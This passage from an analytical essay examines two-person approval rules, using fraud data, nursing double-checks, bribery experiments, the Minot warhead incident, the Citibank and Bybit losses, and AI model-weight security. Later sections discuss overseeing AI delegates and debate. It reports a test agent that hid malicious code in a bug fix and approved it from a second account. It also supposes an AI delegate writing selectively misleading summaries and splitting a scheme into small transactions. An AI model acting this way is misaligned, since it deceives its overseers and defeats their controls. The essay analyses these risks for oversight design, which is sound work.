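| People involved | Share of cases | Lower quartile of losses | Median loss | Upper quartile of losses |
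|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $12,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $35,000 | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $65,000 | $324,000 | $1,600,000 |

The median loss when three or more people act together is almost six times the median for one person, although the ranges of losses overlap a good deal. A quarter of the people who acted alone took at least $250,000, which is twice the median for a pair. According to ACFE, the median probably rises in part because groups are better able to get around controls.

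That may well be right, in which case the controls were holding back people who acted alone. But the same figures could appear if the controls did nothing, because a large fraud may need more people. Falsifying a company's financial statements caused a median loss of $1,000,000, and more than half of those cases involved several people. In any large company, many people work on the accounts, whether or not it has a two-person rule.

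Seniority could also distort the comparison. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, against $50,000 for ordinary employees. If executives are more likely to bring in accomplices, some of the apparent effect of collusion comes from their seniority.

Only 48% of the accomplices were fellow employees, while 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. A purchasing clerk who takes bribes from a supplier counts as part of a group of two, but he may never have needed a second person's approval. The median loss was $372,000 when the accomplices were customers, $240,000 when they were vendors and $200,000 when they were fellow employees.

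The study's most serious limitation is that it includes only frauds that happened and were investigated. A company might have ten thefts by individuals and two by groups, then introduce maker-checker, which prevents eight of the individual thefts and none of the group thefts. Groups would then account for half of the cases instead of a sixth, and the median loss would probably be higher. The remaining cases would look worse even though the rule had prevented two-thirds of the thefts.

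ACFE also reports that anti-fraud controls are "associated with" lower losses and quicker detection. The link may not be causal, because organisations that pay for good controls probably differ from the rest in other ways. Measuring the effect of a two-person rule would require comparing similar branches of a company before and after they adopted it, preferably with the order of adoption chosen at random.

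### Two-party control of AI models

AI companies need to guard a new kind of asset, their models' weights. These are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without the developer's monitoring and safeguards.

In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for two-party control over every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most advanced models. Under this design, nobody has standing access. Staff must ask a co-worker for access each time, give a business reason and accept a time limit.

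Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two-person authorisation for access to model weights. An employee identifies herself with a physical security key and writes a justification, and a second person authorises the request when she makes it. Her access then expires automatically. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report applies the two-person requirement to "other sensitive resources" as well.

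This approval step is looser than the Air Force's rule for warheads. The second employee assesses a reason for access, but the published description includes no requirement that he watch what his colleague does afterwards. The company says only that a thief who takes over one account is less likely to reach the weights.

Dishonest staff are harder to guard against. The protections in the February report aren't designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom the report defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition includes everybody who could make a request under the two-party rule. The rule may still stop some of them, but Anthropic doesn't claim to be protected against them.

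Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the rule is in practice. In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as work still to do, and the February report's entry on two-party access has a redaction. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the next edition, finds that two-party approval is still one of ten listed controls. The company redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. It is reasonable to withhold weaknesses from attackers, but the public then has to rely on the company's word.

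Other companies also handle the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three offer Claude through their own cloud services. Anthropic says it requires equivalent controls from such partners, including approval for access, but a rule for its own employees does not restrain an engineer at a cloud company.

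Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, treated two-party approval as far from sufficient. They graded security in five levels by how capable an attacker each could stop, and recommended keeping weights on a few systems and giving fewer people access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading AI companies at about level three, which should disrupt criminal groups and insiders but not nation states. That rating looks generous to Anthropic on insiders, given the company's own exclusions.

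Software is also taking over some of the second person's work. By 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly in less sensitive files, because human review slowed its engineers down. In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of keeping central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". These searches would give Anthropic a way to detect people after they had got past the two-party rule.

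A test in July 2026 showed why AI insiders belong on that list. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access with their normal safeguards removed. According to the commentary on the August risk report, one agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to approve the change. Software that requires two approvals usually checks only that they come from different accounts. Physical security keys issued to named employees make it harder to create a fake second approver, but most open-source projects let anyone with an email address open an account.

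## How much safety does a second person add?

The more closely two checkers' failures are linked, the less safety the second one adds. When an AI agent approves its own change from a second account, the second approval adds nothing. Two people are never that alike, but they can come close if both have read the same wrong schedule or stand to profit from the same bribe.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a clerk overlooks one bad payment in a hundred, and so does her checker. If their failures are independent, the chance that both overlook a given bad payment is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Adding the checker therefore reduces the bank's misses from one bad payment in 100 to one in 10,000.

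Independence means that a bad payment the maker missed is no harder for the checker to spot than any other bad payment. This is seldom true, because the payments that the maker misses include the best forgeries and those that arrived when both clerks were less attentive, such as at the end of the week.

Swain and Guttmann's handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NUREG/CR-1278, contains a correction for this. Safety analysts use its method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), to estimate how often people in nuclear plants make mistakes. Yang and Park describe THERP's five levels of dependence in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Each level has an equation for the chance that a second action fails once the first has failed. In the table, N is the second person's usual error rate, and both people have an error rate of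 0.01.

| Dependence | Chance that the second person misses what the first missed | Value when N = 0.01 | Chance that both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The formula for low dependence gives the result the bank would get if the checker blindly followed the maker one time in 20 and used her own judgement the other 19 times. In the formula for moderate dependence she follows blindly one time in seven, and in the one for high dependence, half the time.

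Even low dependence reduces the benefit of the second person from a factor of 100 to about 17, and high dependence reduces it to two. A more careful checker would restore little of that benefit. If the checker's error rate fell tenfold to 0.001, the joint rate under low dependence would fall only from 0.0006 to 0.0005. Dependence also limits the benefit of adding more people. Three people, each highly dependent on the one before, would all miss about 0.0026 of the bad payments, which is more than two people with moderate dependence would miss.

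These figures are rough. Yang and Park criticise how the handbook's values were assigned and use experimental data to update the equations. Herberger and Boring (2016) note in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that one person's error can also make the next person's success more likely. For example, a checker who knows that a colleague is sloppy may check more carefully. The THERP formulas leave out this kind of dependence, since none of them can raise the second person's chance of success above its usual level.

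### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals are a good source of evidence on honest mistakes because a single hospital may require more than a thousand double checks a day. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order, works out the dose and inspects the syringe without hearing what the first nurse found. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, and the second checks whether it seems right.

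Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and found too little evidence to say that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Seven of the 13 studies they included compared the two methods, and only two of those seven were of good quality.

One of the two good studies was a simulation in which Douglass and colleagues (2018) gave 43 pairs of nurses a case with two planted errors, a wrong drug and a wrong dose. In the double-check group, all the pairs caught the wrong drug but only 33% caught the wrong dose, compared with 54% and 9% in the single-check group. The double-check group was giving insulin and the other group midazolam, a sedative, so some of the difference may come from nurses' habits with each drug. In the other study, Härkänen and colleagues (2015) observed 1,058 doses in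 a Finnish hospital. The odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked, but the checks were not randomly assigned.

The larger trials were weaker because of how they counted errors. Kruse's 1992 trial covered 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards and found 2.1 errors per 1,000 with double-checking and 3.0 without. It relied on staff to report some kinds of error themselves. Researchers who watch nurses typically find errors in 20% to 25% of doses, so the trial probably missed nearly all errors. Modic's 2016 trial of insulin injections used anonymous self-reports in the double-check group and patients' records in the other, which would have made double-checking look better than it was. Even so, the benefit was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the same nurse giving many injections.

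The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, agreed that good studies were scarce, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* defended the selective use of independent checks in hospitals. ISMP has a point, because a lack of good studies doesn't show that the checks are ineffective.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020) describes a later and much better study. Observers shadowed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney and recorded 5,140 doses given to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts.

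The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses skipped the check or left it incomplete for only 231 of these, so the comparison group was small. They made 72 errors per 100 doses when they completed the check and 71 when they didn't. One dose can contain several errors, and about four in ten contained at least one. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The result is consistent with a modest benefit but hard to reconcile with anything like a hundredfold improvement.

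The hospital's policy called for independent checks and included a flow chart of each nurse's role. But nurses checked only 36 of the 3,563 doses (1%) independently. For 92.5% of the doses, one nurse primed the other. The study is therefore good evidence that primed checks add little, but it provides no real evidence about independent checks.

Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses. Nurses double-checked 416 of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. A nurse who asks for help because something worries her may get more attention from a colleague than one who asks because the rules require it. But nurses were also more likely to double-check when they weren't doing two things at once. The researchers adjusted for this, but they couldn't adjust for every other difference between calm and busy moments.

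Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Westbrook and colleagues estimated that the required checks used about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital and cost A$2.7 million a year. Nurses might have prevented more errors by spending some of that time on something else.

Other studies also suggest that much double-checking is recorded but not fully carried out. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a documented check isn't necessarily an independent one, and lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. In the hospital simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. Nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates, while doctors were better at noticing a recorded allergy. This suggests that two people from different professions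 might be less likely than two nurses to miss the same errors.

Surveys of hospital practice are harder to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units* covered 89 Italian units. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. If the checks explained this difference, units that did no double-checking at this stage should have had the highest odds, but their odds were not significantly higher than those of units that checked every drug. Differences in how willingly units report errors could also produce this pattern.

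### Two people and a bribe

Unlike a nurse who lets a wrong dose through by mistake, a corrupt official takes a bribe deliberately. Economists have used laboratory games to test whether adding a second official, which they call the four-eyes principle, helps prevent corruption.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schickora (2011) ran such a game with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted the money then decided whether to do the briber a favour, which cost her 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public. Either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders stood in for the public. The same people played together for ten rounds.

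In some versions, two officials had to agree. If they disagreed, they chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest choice won, so either official could block a corrupt deal. A single official completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time, so if two similar officials had decided independently, both would have agreed to one only about 6% of the time.

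The pairs completed 47% of the deals when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. Schickora's explanation is that two people were better than one at seeing how much they could earn by cooperating with the briber round after round. In their messages, arguments about profit displaced arguments about harm to others.

The result may not hold in every version of the game. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) compared pairs of bribe-takers who could talk with pairs who couldn't, and found no significant effect on their behaviour. If that held up in a larger experiment, conversation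 would be a less likely explanation for Schickora's result.

Bank staff or officials may not behave like Schickora's participants, who were anonymous and could not report a partner or lose a job. In his game, the offer also reached both officials automatically. A clerk who wants to steal from a bank has to approach a colleague, who may go straight to the manager. But people who have worked together for years may know whom to approach, and ACFE's fraud cases show that some employees do find accomplices.

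Schickora paid both officials out of the bribe, whereas a bank's checker normally earns the same salary whether or not she approves a payment. His experiment shows that a veto can add very little safety when both people who hold it would lose money by using it. It is much weaker evidence against a rule that gives the second signature to somebody with nothing to gain from approving.

### Can a second person make things worse?

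After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that adding guards might make the facilities less secure. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) was about security forces, but his argument applies to any system that relies on extra people. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, summarises it as three mechanisms: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

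In a common-mode error, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Usually this only makes the extra safeguard useless, but an added guard can also cause the failure. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one who would. If any guard can open the store alone, each added guard increases the risk of theft, while a two-person rule reduces it.

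Social shirking means that people make less effort because they expect someone else to catch the problem. Koyama and colleagues mention qualitative studies in which responsibility became diffused between two nurses, or a junior nurse didn't correct a senior one. In the earlier arithmetic, suppose that having a checker doubles the maker's error rate from 0.01 to 0.02. Under high dependence, the checker misses about half of these errors, so the bank's error rate is about 0.01, the same as without a checker. Under low dependence, the maker would have to make about 17 times as many errors before the pair did worse than she had done alone.

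Overcompensation means that an organisation takes greater risks because it feels safer. For example, a bank might let its clerks send payments ten times as large once two people check them. With low dependence, the bank's expected losses would still fall by about 40%, but with moderate dependence they would rise by about half.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible under certain assumptions, but not how often it occurs at real sites. Sagan's argument is strongest as a warning against assuming that more people must be better. It doesn't show that a second person usually does harm. The arithmetic suggests that adding one does harm mainly when the pair is already highly dependent or when the organisation takes on much more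 risk in response.

### Six warheads at Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with 12 cruise missiles under its wings, six on each of two racks called pylons. The Air Force was supposed to have removed the missiles' nuclear warheads before the flight, but six missiles still had them, and the crew didn't know.

According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), four groups were each supposed to verify what the missiles contained: the crew that opened the storage shelter, the convoy crew that towed the pylons, the crew chief at the aircraft, and the aircrew. If each group had independently missed one error in 100, all four would have missed the same error one time in 100 million. With high dependence between each group and the next, all four would have missed it about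 one time in 800.

The groups' errors had a common cause. The munitions squadron had decided to send a different pylon from the one first planned, but its everyday work documents still listed the original pylon, which nobody had prepared. Everyone who relied on those documents therefore expected missiles without warheads. To check, someone had to shine a flashlight through a small window in each missile and read the label inside.

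According to the Air Force's own inquiry, Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, the team instead had the pylon out of its shelter within about 22 minutes, too little time to check all five pylons inside. The Defense Science Board says this first check should take about 45 minutes. The pylon lacked the signs that marked prepared missiles, although the other one had them, and nobody on the team noticed the difference. The other pylon was safe, but a tow driver admitted that he had skipped the check on it because he was already sure.

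While the team was at the shelters, a colleague warned by phone that the pylon hadn't been through her shop and wasn't ready. The man she told checked a schedule, didn't find the pylon on it, and called the team. Someone there told him he had the wrong schedule. After seeing another schedule and the notes on a whiteboard, he concluded that the pylon was due to go and let the matter drop. The first schedule had supported her warning, but he relied on sources that repeated the planning mistake, and nobody looked at the missiles. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the operation if the man had called her back.

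The control centre could have looked up the pylon in a database but didn't. The crew that attached the missiles to the aircraft had no instruction to check for warheads. The navigator was supposed to check all 12 missiles but looked at only one, on the safe pylon. An Air Force briefer concludes in DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* that nobody had ever inspected the other pylon.

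The checks at Minot would have been easy, but people didn't do them. The failure is therefore closer to Sagan's shirking than to the case of two clerks who both look at a forged invoice and are both fooled. Raaberg's description of the squadron's planners fits this well: "They trusted each other, but never verified the information they received." The Defense Science Board adds that staff had shortened the procedures over the years to save time. Bomber crews no longer signed for weapons by serial number at each handover, although missile crews still did. Some staff didn't think an instruction to "verify" the payload required them to look at it.

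Another check found the warheads, so the incident isn't evidence that fewer checks would have been safer. The convoy crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and checked the missiles, although the flight was supposed to carry only unarmed ones. By then, 36 hours had passed with the weapons unaccounted for, according to PBS's *Air Force Officers Fired Over Mistaken Flying of Nuclear Warheads* (2007).

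Inspectors were another layer of protection, but the Defense Science Board found that they had failed to detect the drift in procedures. More inspection wasn't an obvious remedy, and Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, reports that three and a half years after the flight the board recommended fewer inspections of nuclear bomber and missile units. One unannounced test at Minot had found the relevant problem before the flight. On 25 June 2007, a two-person crew failed an evaluation of how it entered storage shelters and checked missiles. The sergeant on that crew was doing the same job on the day the team towed out the warheads.

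## Does a two-person rule work when neither person can judge the action?

At Minot, anyone who shone a flashlight into the missiles would have found the warheads. In other cases, neither person understands what they are looking at. They can still stop some bad acts by confirming who gave an order and whether it stays within a limit, but they can't tell whether an order that passes those checks is a good idea. Two very expensive mistakes in finance illustrate the difference, which matters even more when the proposal comes from an AI system that knows more than the people signing for it.

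### Citibank, August 2020

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, Revlon wanted to pay about $7.8 million in accrued interest. The loan itself wasn't due until 2023.

A few lenders were exchanging their part of the old loan for part of a new one that day, so Citibank had to rebuild the old loan without them. This complicated a simple payment. According to the appeal court's opinion in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2nd Cir. 2022), the easiest and perhaps the only way to handle it in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The staff then had to divert the $894 million principal to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money inside the bank.

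Flexcube sent money out of the bank unless somebody overrode that default in all three of the fields listed in Citibank's manual. The maker, the checker and the approver all wrongly thought that one field was enough. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

The maker set the one field and, at 5:45 p.m., asked the checker to approve the transaction. The checker reviewed it and passed it to the approver, who replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." When the checker went to release the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without giving the amount, and a prompt to continue. He expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked yes. About an hour later the maker sent round screenshots that listed $894 million of principal as paid, which he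 took to mean paid into the wash account.

The checker noticed that the money was missing at about nine the next morning, during a routine comparison of the previous day's credits and debits. The team still thought the software, Flexcube, had failed, and the approver told his colleagues it wasn't working properly. He didn't report that the mistake was the bank's own until the early afternoon.

Citibank asked the lenders to return the principal. Some sent back about $385 million, but ten investment managers kept about $500 million. Revlon appeared to be insolvent, and its loan had been trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. A trial judge let the managers keep the money in 2021. The appeal court overturned his judgment in 2022 because the loan wasn't due yet and the managers had had enough warning of a mistake. None of them had phoned Citibank, an "easy further step" that the passage quoted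 in SDNY Blog's *Second Circuit Citibank Can Recoup 500 Million Accidental Debt Repayment* says they should have taken. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* records that Citibank settled with all ten in December 2022.

The managers didn't need to know anything about Flexcube to notice something odd. An administrator at one firm wrote that he was surprised to see a full repayment, because Citibank's statement mentioned only interest. Citibank could have made the same comparison before it sent the money. It meant to pay $7.8 million and was about to pay more than 100 times as much. Revlon had supplied only enough money for the interest. If the bank had barred its staff from sending lenders more than the borrower had provided, a clerk or a program could have applied that rule without knowing what any of the three fields did.

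### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit is a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. It kept much of its customers' ether, a digital currency, in an offline "cold wallet" and occasionally moved some to an online wallet. No single employee could make these transfers. On 21 February 2025 the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to sign one, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. Half an hour after Zhou signed, his chief financial officer phoned to say all the ether was gone.

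The executives had approved the transfer through a web page run by another company, Safe. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how hackers tricked a Safe developer, took over his computer and used stolen credentials to get into the company's cloud account. They worked during his normal hours to avoid notice, then changed the page's code in a way that affected only Bybit's wallets. The page showed the executives an ordinary transfer to the right destination, but their signatures authorised something else.

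The Wilson Center says the executives signed a change of destination, while the Oman Observer says that Zhou handed over control of the account. An analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits, *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), supports the second version. Bybit's wallet permitted an operation called delegatecall, which let the attackers alter the wallet itself. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the loss of about $1.5 billion to North Korean hackers.

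Each signer should have had another source of information, because people who sign large cryptocurrency transfers generally keep their keys on a hardware wallet, a small device with its own display. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says that the Bybit signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. Trail of Bits thinks they probably relied on a single interface.

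### Would more signers have helped?

A fourth or even a tenth Bybit executive looking at the same web page would have seen the same ordinary transfer. A false screen misleads everyone who relies on it, however careful they are, so this is an extreme case of the dependence in the earlier arithmetic.

More signers could have helped only if one of them had checked the transaction against an independent source. Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of doing so. With three signers, the chance that at least one makes the check is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With ten, it is about 40%. Bybit would have done far better to require one of its three signers to make the check every time.

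The same goes for Citibank, except that its staff had the evidence in front of them. They could have found two unset fields by comparing the screen with the manual, so better training would have helped. At Bybit, even an expert on digital wallets would have approved the transfer if she had read only the web page.

Trail of Bits recommends a remedy that requires care more than expertise. A signer runs a checking program on a separate, secure computer and compares the transaction's hash there with the one on her hardware wallet. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the transaction. In practice, changing any detail of the transaction produces a different string, and she can see that two strings differ without knowing how they were calculated. But matching strings show only that both machines have the same transaction, so the program must also show her what the transaction does,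 using information that the attackers haven't altered.

### What people can verify without understanding

In each of these examples, a person can check an act she doesn't understand if she has something definite to compare it with, such as a limit or a page of a manual. She has nothing like that for the questions at the bottom of this table.

| Question | Can an uninformed signer answer it? | How, or why not |
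|---|---|---|
| Who ordered this? | Yes | She can check a code or call the person on a number she already has. |
| Is it within the limits? | Yes | She can compare the true amount with a written limit, but may miss a large act divided into small ones. |
| Did people follow the procedure? | Yes | She can compare the record with the manual, but the manual may be wrong. |
| Is it the type of act that the request describes? | Usually | She needs a clear definition and details that don't come from the person making the request. |
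| What will happen as a result? | No | She would need to understand the subject, and often to predict how other people will react. |
| Does it have a hidden purpose? | No | A harmful act can have the same paperwork as a harmless one. |
| Was there a better alternative? | No | She sees the proposal and not the options that somebody rejected or never considered. |

The Citibank payment would have failed the tests of amount and procedure. The Bybit transaction would have failed the test of type, because the request described a transfer but the actual operation changed the wallet. People who didn't understand the underlying software could therefore have prevented both disasters. Neither case involved a very bad plan that was accurately described.

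Software can also do most of the checks in the top half of the table, so a company might reasonably ask why it pays two human signers who do nothing else. The best answer is that someone can tamper with the software, as happened at Safe. That risk justifies a human check only if the person uses a separate channel rather than reading the same software's output.

### An AI delegate that knows more than its signers

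Suppose the manufacturer's AI delegate proposes dropping a long-standing supplier and signing a five-year contract with a new one. The plan involves 40 payments of $900,000 each. Two managers have to approve it, and neither knows much about the market for the parts.

They can confirm that the proposal came from the company's own system. They can see that each payment is below their $1 million limit, that the system collected three bids as the rules require, and that the new supplier is on the approved list. If they add up the payments, they will also see that the plan costs $36 million. But they won't know whether the new supplier will go bankrupt in two years, or whether the system left out a fourth bidder that would have been cheaper and safer.

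The managers have a further problem if the AI delegate writes the summary they read. The summary then has the same role as the web page at Bybit. It can mislead them without any false statements, because the system can choose which facts to include. If its developers trained it partly on whether people approved its proposals, it may have learned to write proposals that people approve, which are not always good ones.

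A hash can prove that the contract the managers sign is the one they read, but nobody can calculate from the text whether the contract is wise. The managers can get independent information about the supplier by calling its other customers or paying an analyst. This takes time and money, and it works less well the further the plan goes beyond what the customers and the analyst understand.

Limits also become easier to get around. A clerk who splits a payment to stay under a limit has to hope that nobody adds up the pieces. An AI delegate that handles all of a company's purchases could spread one scheme over hundreds of ordinary transactions, each with a sensible explanation. Signers who see the transactions one at a time would find nothing to object to. They would need to see the total effect, and the AI delegate might be the only one able to calculate it.

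### Can people check a plan they couldn't have made?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, takes the most pessimistic view of human checks. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that no plan people could check would be powerful enough to save the world. Some people hope to keep artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's) safe by having it only propose plans, which humans would check before carrying them out, and Yudkowsky is responding to them.

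Yudkowsky argues that a very capable system searches through possibilities that people haven't thought of, so they can't prepare for all of them. A human reviewer sees the text of a proposal, but what matters is the long chain of events it would set off in a world that people understand poorly. The system may also be hiding its aims. He thinks that if people could follow the whole chain well enough to be confident in a plan, the plan would be too weak to make the difference they need.

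Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), considers this claim overconfident and probably wrong. He thinks that in virtually every field of research and development, it is much easier to verify a result than to produce one. An engineer who could not design a better battery can still measure how long it lasts. Similarly, the managers in the earlier example could order a small batch of parts before signing a five-year contract.

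John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, identifies this as the main source of his disagreements with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that if he came to believe that checking solutions was generally easy, most of his other views about AI would shift to match Christiano's.

Sceptics have a good counterexample in a company that hires a contractor to write part of an app. The company can see whether the app runs, but it will have great trouble confirming that the code has no security holes. In principle it could use software that proves programs correct, but it would first have to state exactly what it wanted in a formal language, which may take as much work as writing the code.

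Computer science has a starker example. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can determine for every program whether it will stop. The author's job is easier because she can stick to simple programs she understands, while the checker must handle any program.

A checker can refuse any program she can't follow. She then needs to be able to judge only the programs she approves, and she can require the author to submit simple ones. The managers could likewise tell their AI delegate to propose only plans they can understand. They would lose some good plans this way, and Yudkowsky claims that these include all the ones that would matter most.

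Yudkowsky's claim is hard to prove because it covers every possible plan, and one counterexample would refute it. Mathematics nearly provides one. If an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, a simple program can check every step, however brilliant the idea behind it. But someone still has to decide whether the theorem establishes anything useful about the real world, and few large decisions come with a proof. For ordinary decisions, Christiano's position seems stronger, because people can often test a plan on a small scale and undo it if it fails. Yudkowsky's is more persuasive where the plan has to work the first time, or where the system might behave well during a trial and badly afterwards.

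The two sides also sometimes argue about different claims. The weaker claim is that people can recognise some good proposals when they see them. The much stronger one is that they can tell every good proposal from every bad one that looks good. The weaker claim is enough for a committee that needs only one useful plan and can reject the rest. An approver who has to rule on everything an AI delegate proposes needs something closer to the stronger one.

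### Using another AI to find the faults

If the signers can't find what is wrong with a plan, another AI system might find it for them. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argues for this in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* with an example from programming. People are bad at finding all the bugs in code, but if a language model points to a line and describes an input that would make it fail, a programmer can confirm the bug much more easily than find it herself.

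A hypothetical example shows how much a second AI system might help a human reviewer. Suppose one line of a 10,000-line program is harmful, and the reviewer has time to study 200 lines. If she picks them at random, she has a 2% chance of reading the harmful one. Suppose instead that the second system gives her a list of five suspicious places, which includes the harmful line 80% of the time. If she recognises the problem nine times out of ten when she looks at it, she has a 72% chance of catching it.

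Nearly all of this improvement comes from the search. The reviewer still has to recognise the harmful line, and two managers who don't understand the market may not recognise a valid objection to a contract. False alarms make this harder. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful and the second system objects to 5% of the harmless ones. For every 1,000 plans, the managers will receive about 50 mistaken objections and at most one correct one. Managers who can't tell the difference could dismiss every objection and still be right about 98% of the time.

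Debate is meant to help with the judgement as well as the search. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. One might argue that the new supplier is financially sound. The other replies that the supplier has to repay a large loan next year, and cites a page of its accounts. The managers can't assess the whole contract, but they can read that page. Ideally, the exchanges narrow the disagreement to a point that an ordinary person can settle.

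Some disagreements may never reach such a point. A misleading argument can take one sentence when the rebuttal needs 50 pages of economics, and the judge may then side with the clearer speaker. Both systems may also miss the same problem, especially if one company trained them on similar data. The managers would then be like the Citibank approver, who received a confident summary from two people who shared his misunderstanding.

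Leike's example gives a good reason to expect assisted review to help, but it doesn't measure how much. To measure that, researchers can plant faults in a set of plans and compare what people catch with and without assistance. They also need to count the good plans people reject. Some test cases need an assistant that is wrong or trying to hide something, because a reviewer who does well with an honest assistant may simply be agreeing with it.

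### What two uninformed people can still do

Two people who can't judge a plan still slow it down. Citibank found its mistake about 15 hours after the payment, so holding the transfer overnight would have kept the money in the bank if someone had used that time to compare the outgoing amounts with the expected ones. The Wilson Center suggests delaying large withdrawals for similar reasons. Speed mattered more at Bybit than at Citibank because nobody could take the thieves to court. By 20 March, according to Zhou, they had converted 86% of the stolen ether into bitcoin. But a delay helps only if someone uses it to check the right thing, so three executives would gain nothing by waiting a day and then rereading the same false web page.

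They can also refuse whole categories of act. They then don't need to judge each case, because someone with the necessary knowledge has already decided that no act of that type should go ahead, or at least not by the ordinary route. If Bybit had barred delegatecall operations from its wallet, the attackers couldn't have used them, whatever the executives believed they were signing. A company might forbid its AI delegate from giving itself new access, deleting records or changing the rules on who must approve its actions. The two people must be able to see whether an act falls into a forbidden category. For example, two clerks can check whether a payment goes to a new account, even if they can't tell whether it would harm the company.

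A category rule will also block some good acts. If the manufacturer's supplier really does change banks, its next payment will be late. Blocking some good acts is usually acceptable when the forbidden acts are rare and could do severe harm, but less so when the rule stops several legitimate payments a day and staff start looking for ways round it.

Finally, the two people can refuse to do something plainly wrong. A clerk doesn't need to understand an economic plan to object to an order in it to stop paying pensions to everyone who signed a petition. A launch crew can't tell whether an order is wise, but both officers know what a nuclear missile does to a city. An expert may even be worse at this judgement if she is used to thinking of people as entries in a model.

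This only works if the person can see what she is helping to do. The clerk might receive a list of account numbers to suspend, with no mention of pensions or the petition. An AI delegate that divides its plans into small technical steps for efficiency could produce such a list without intending to deceive her. For her to be able to refuse, the request has to state in plain language what will happen and to whom, and someone other than the AI delegate has to check that the statement is true.

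The signers could go further and refuse anything that nobody can explain to them. At Citibank, asking what the other two fields were for might have prevented a dispute over $500 million that lasted more than two years. But an AI delegate's best plans might also be ones that nobody can explain, and the signers would then refuse those too.

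## What happens when a person who refuses can be replaced?

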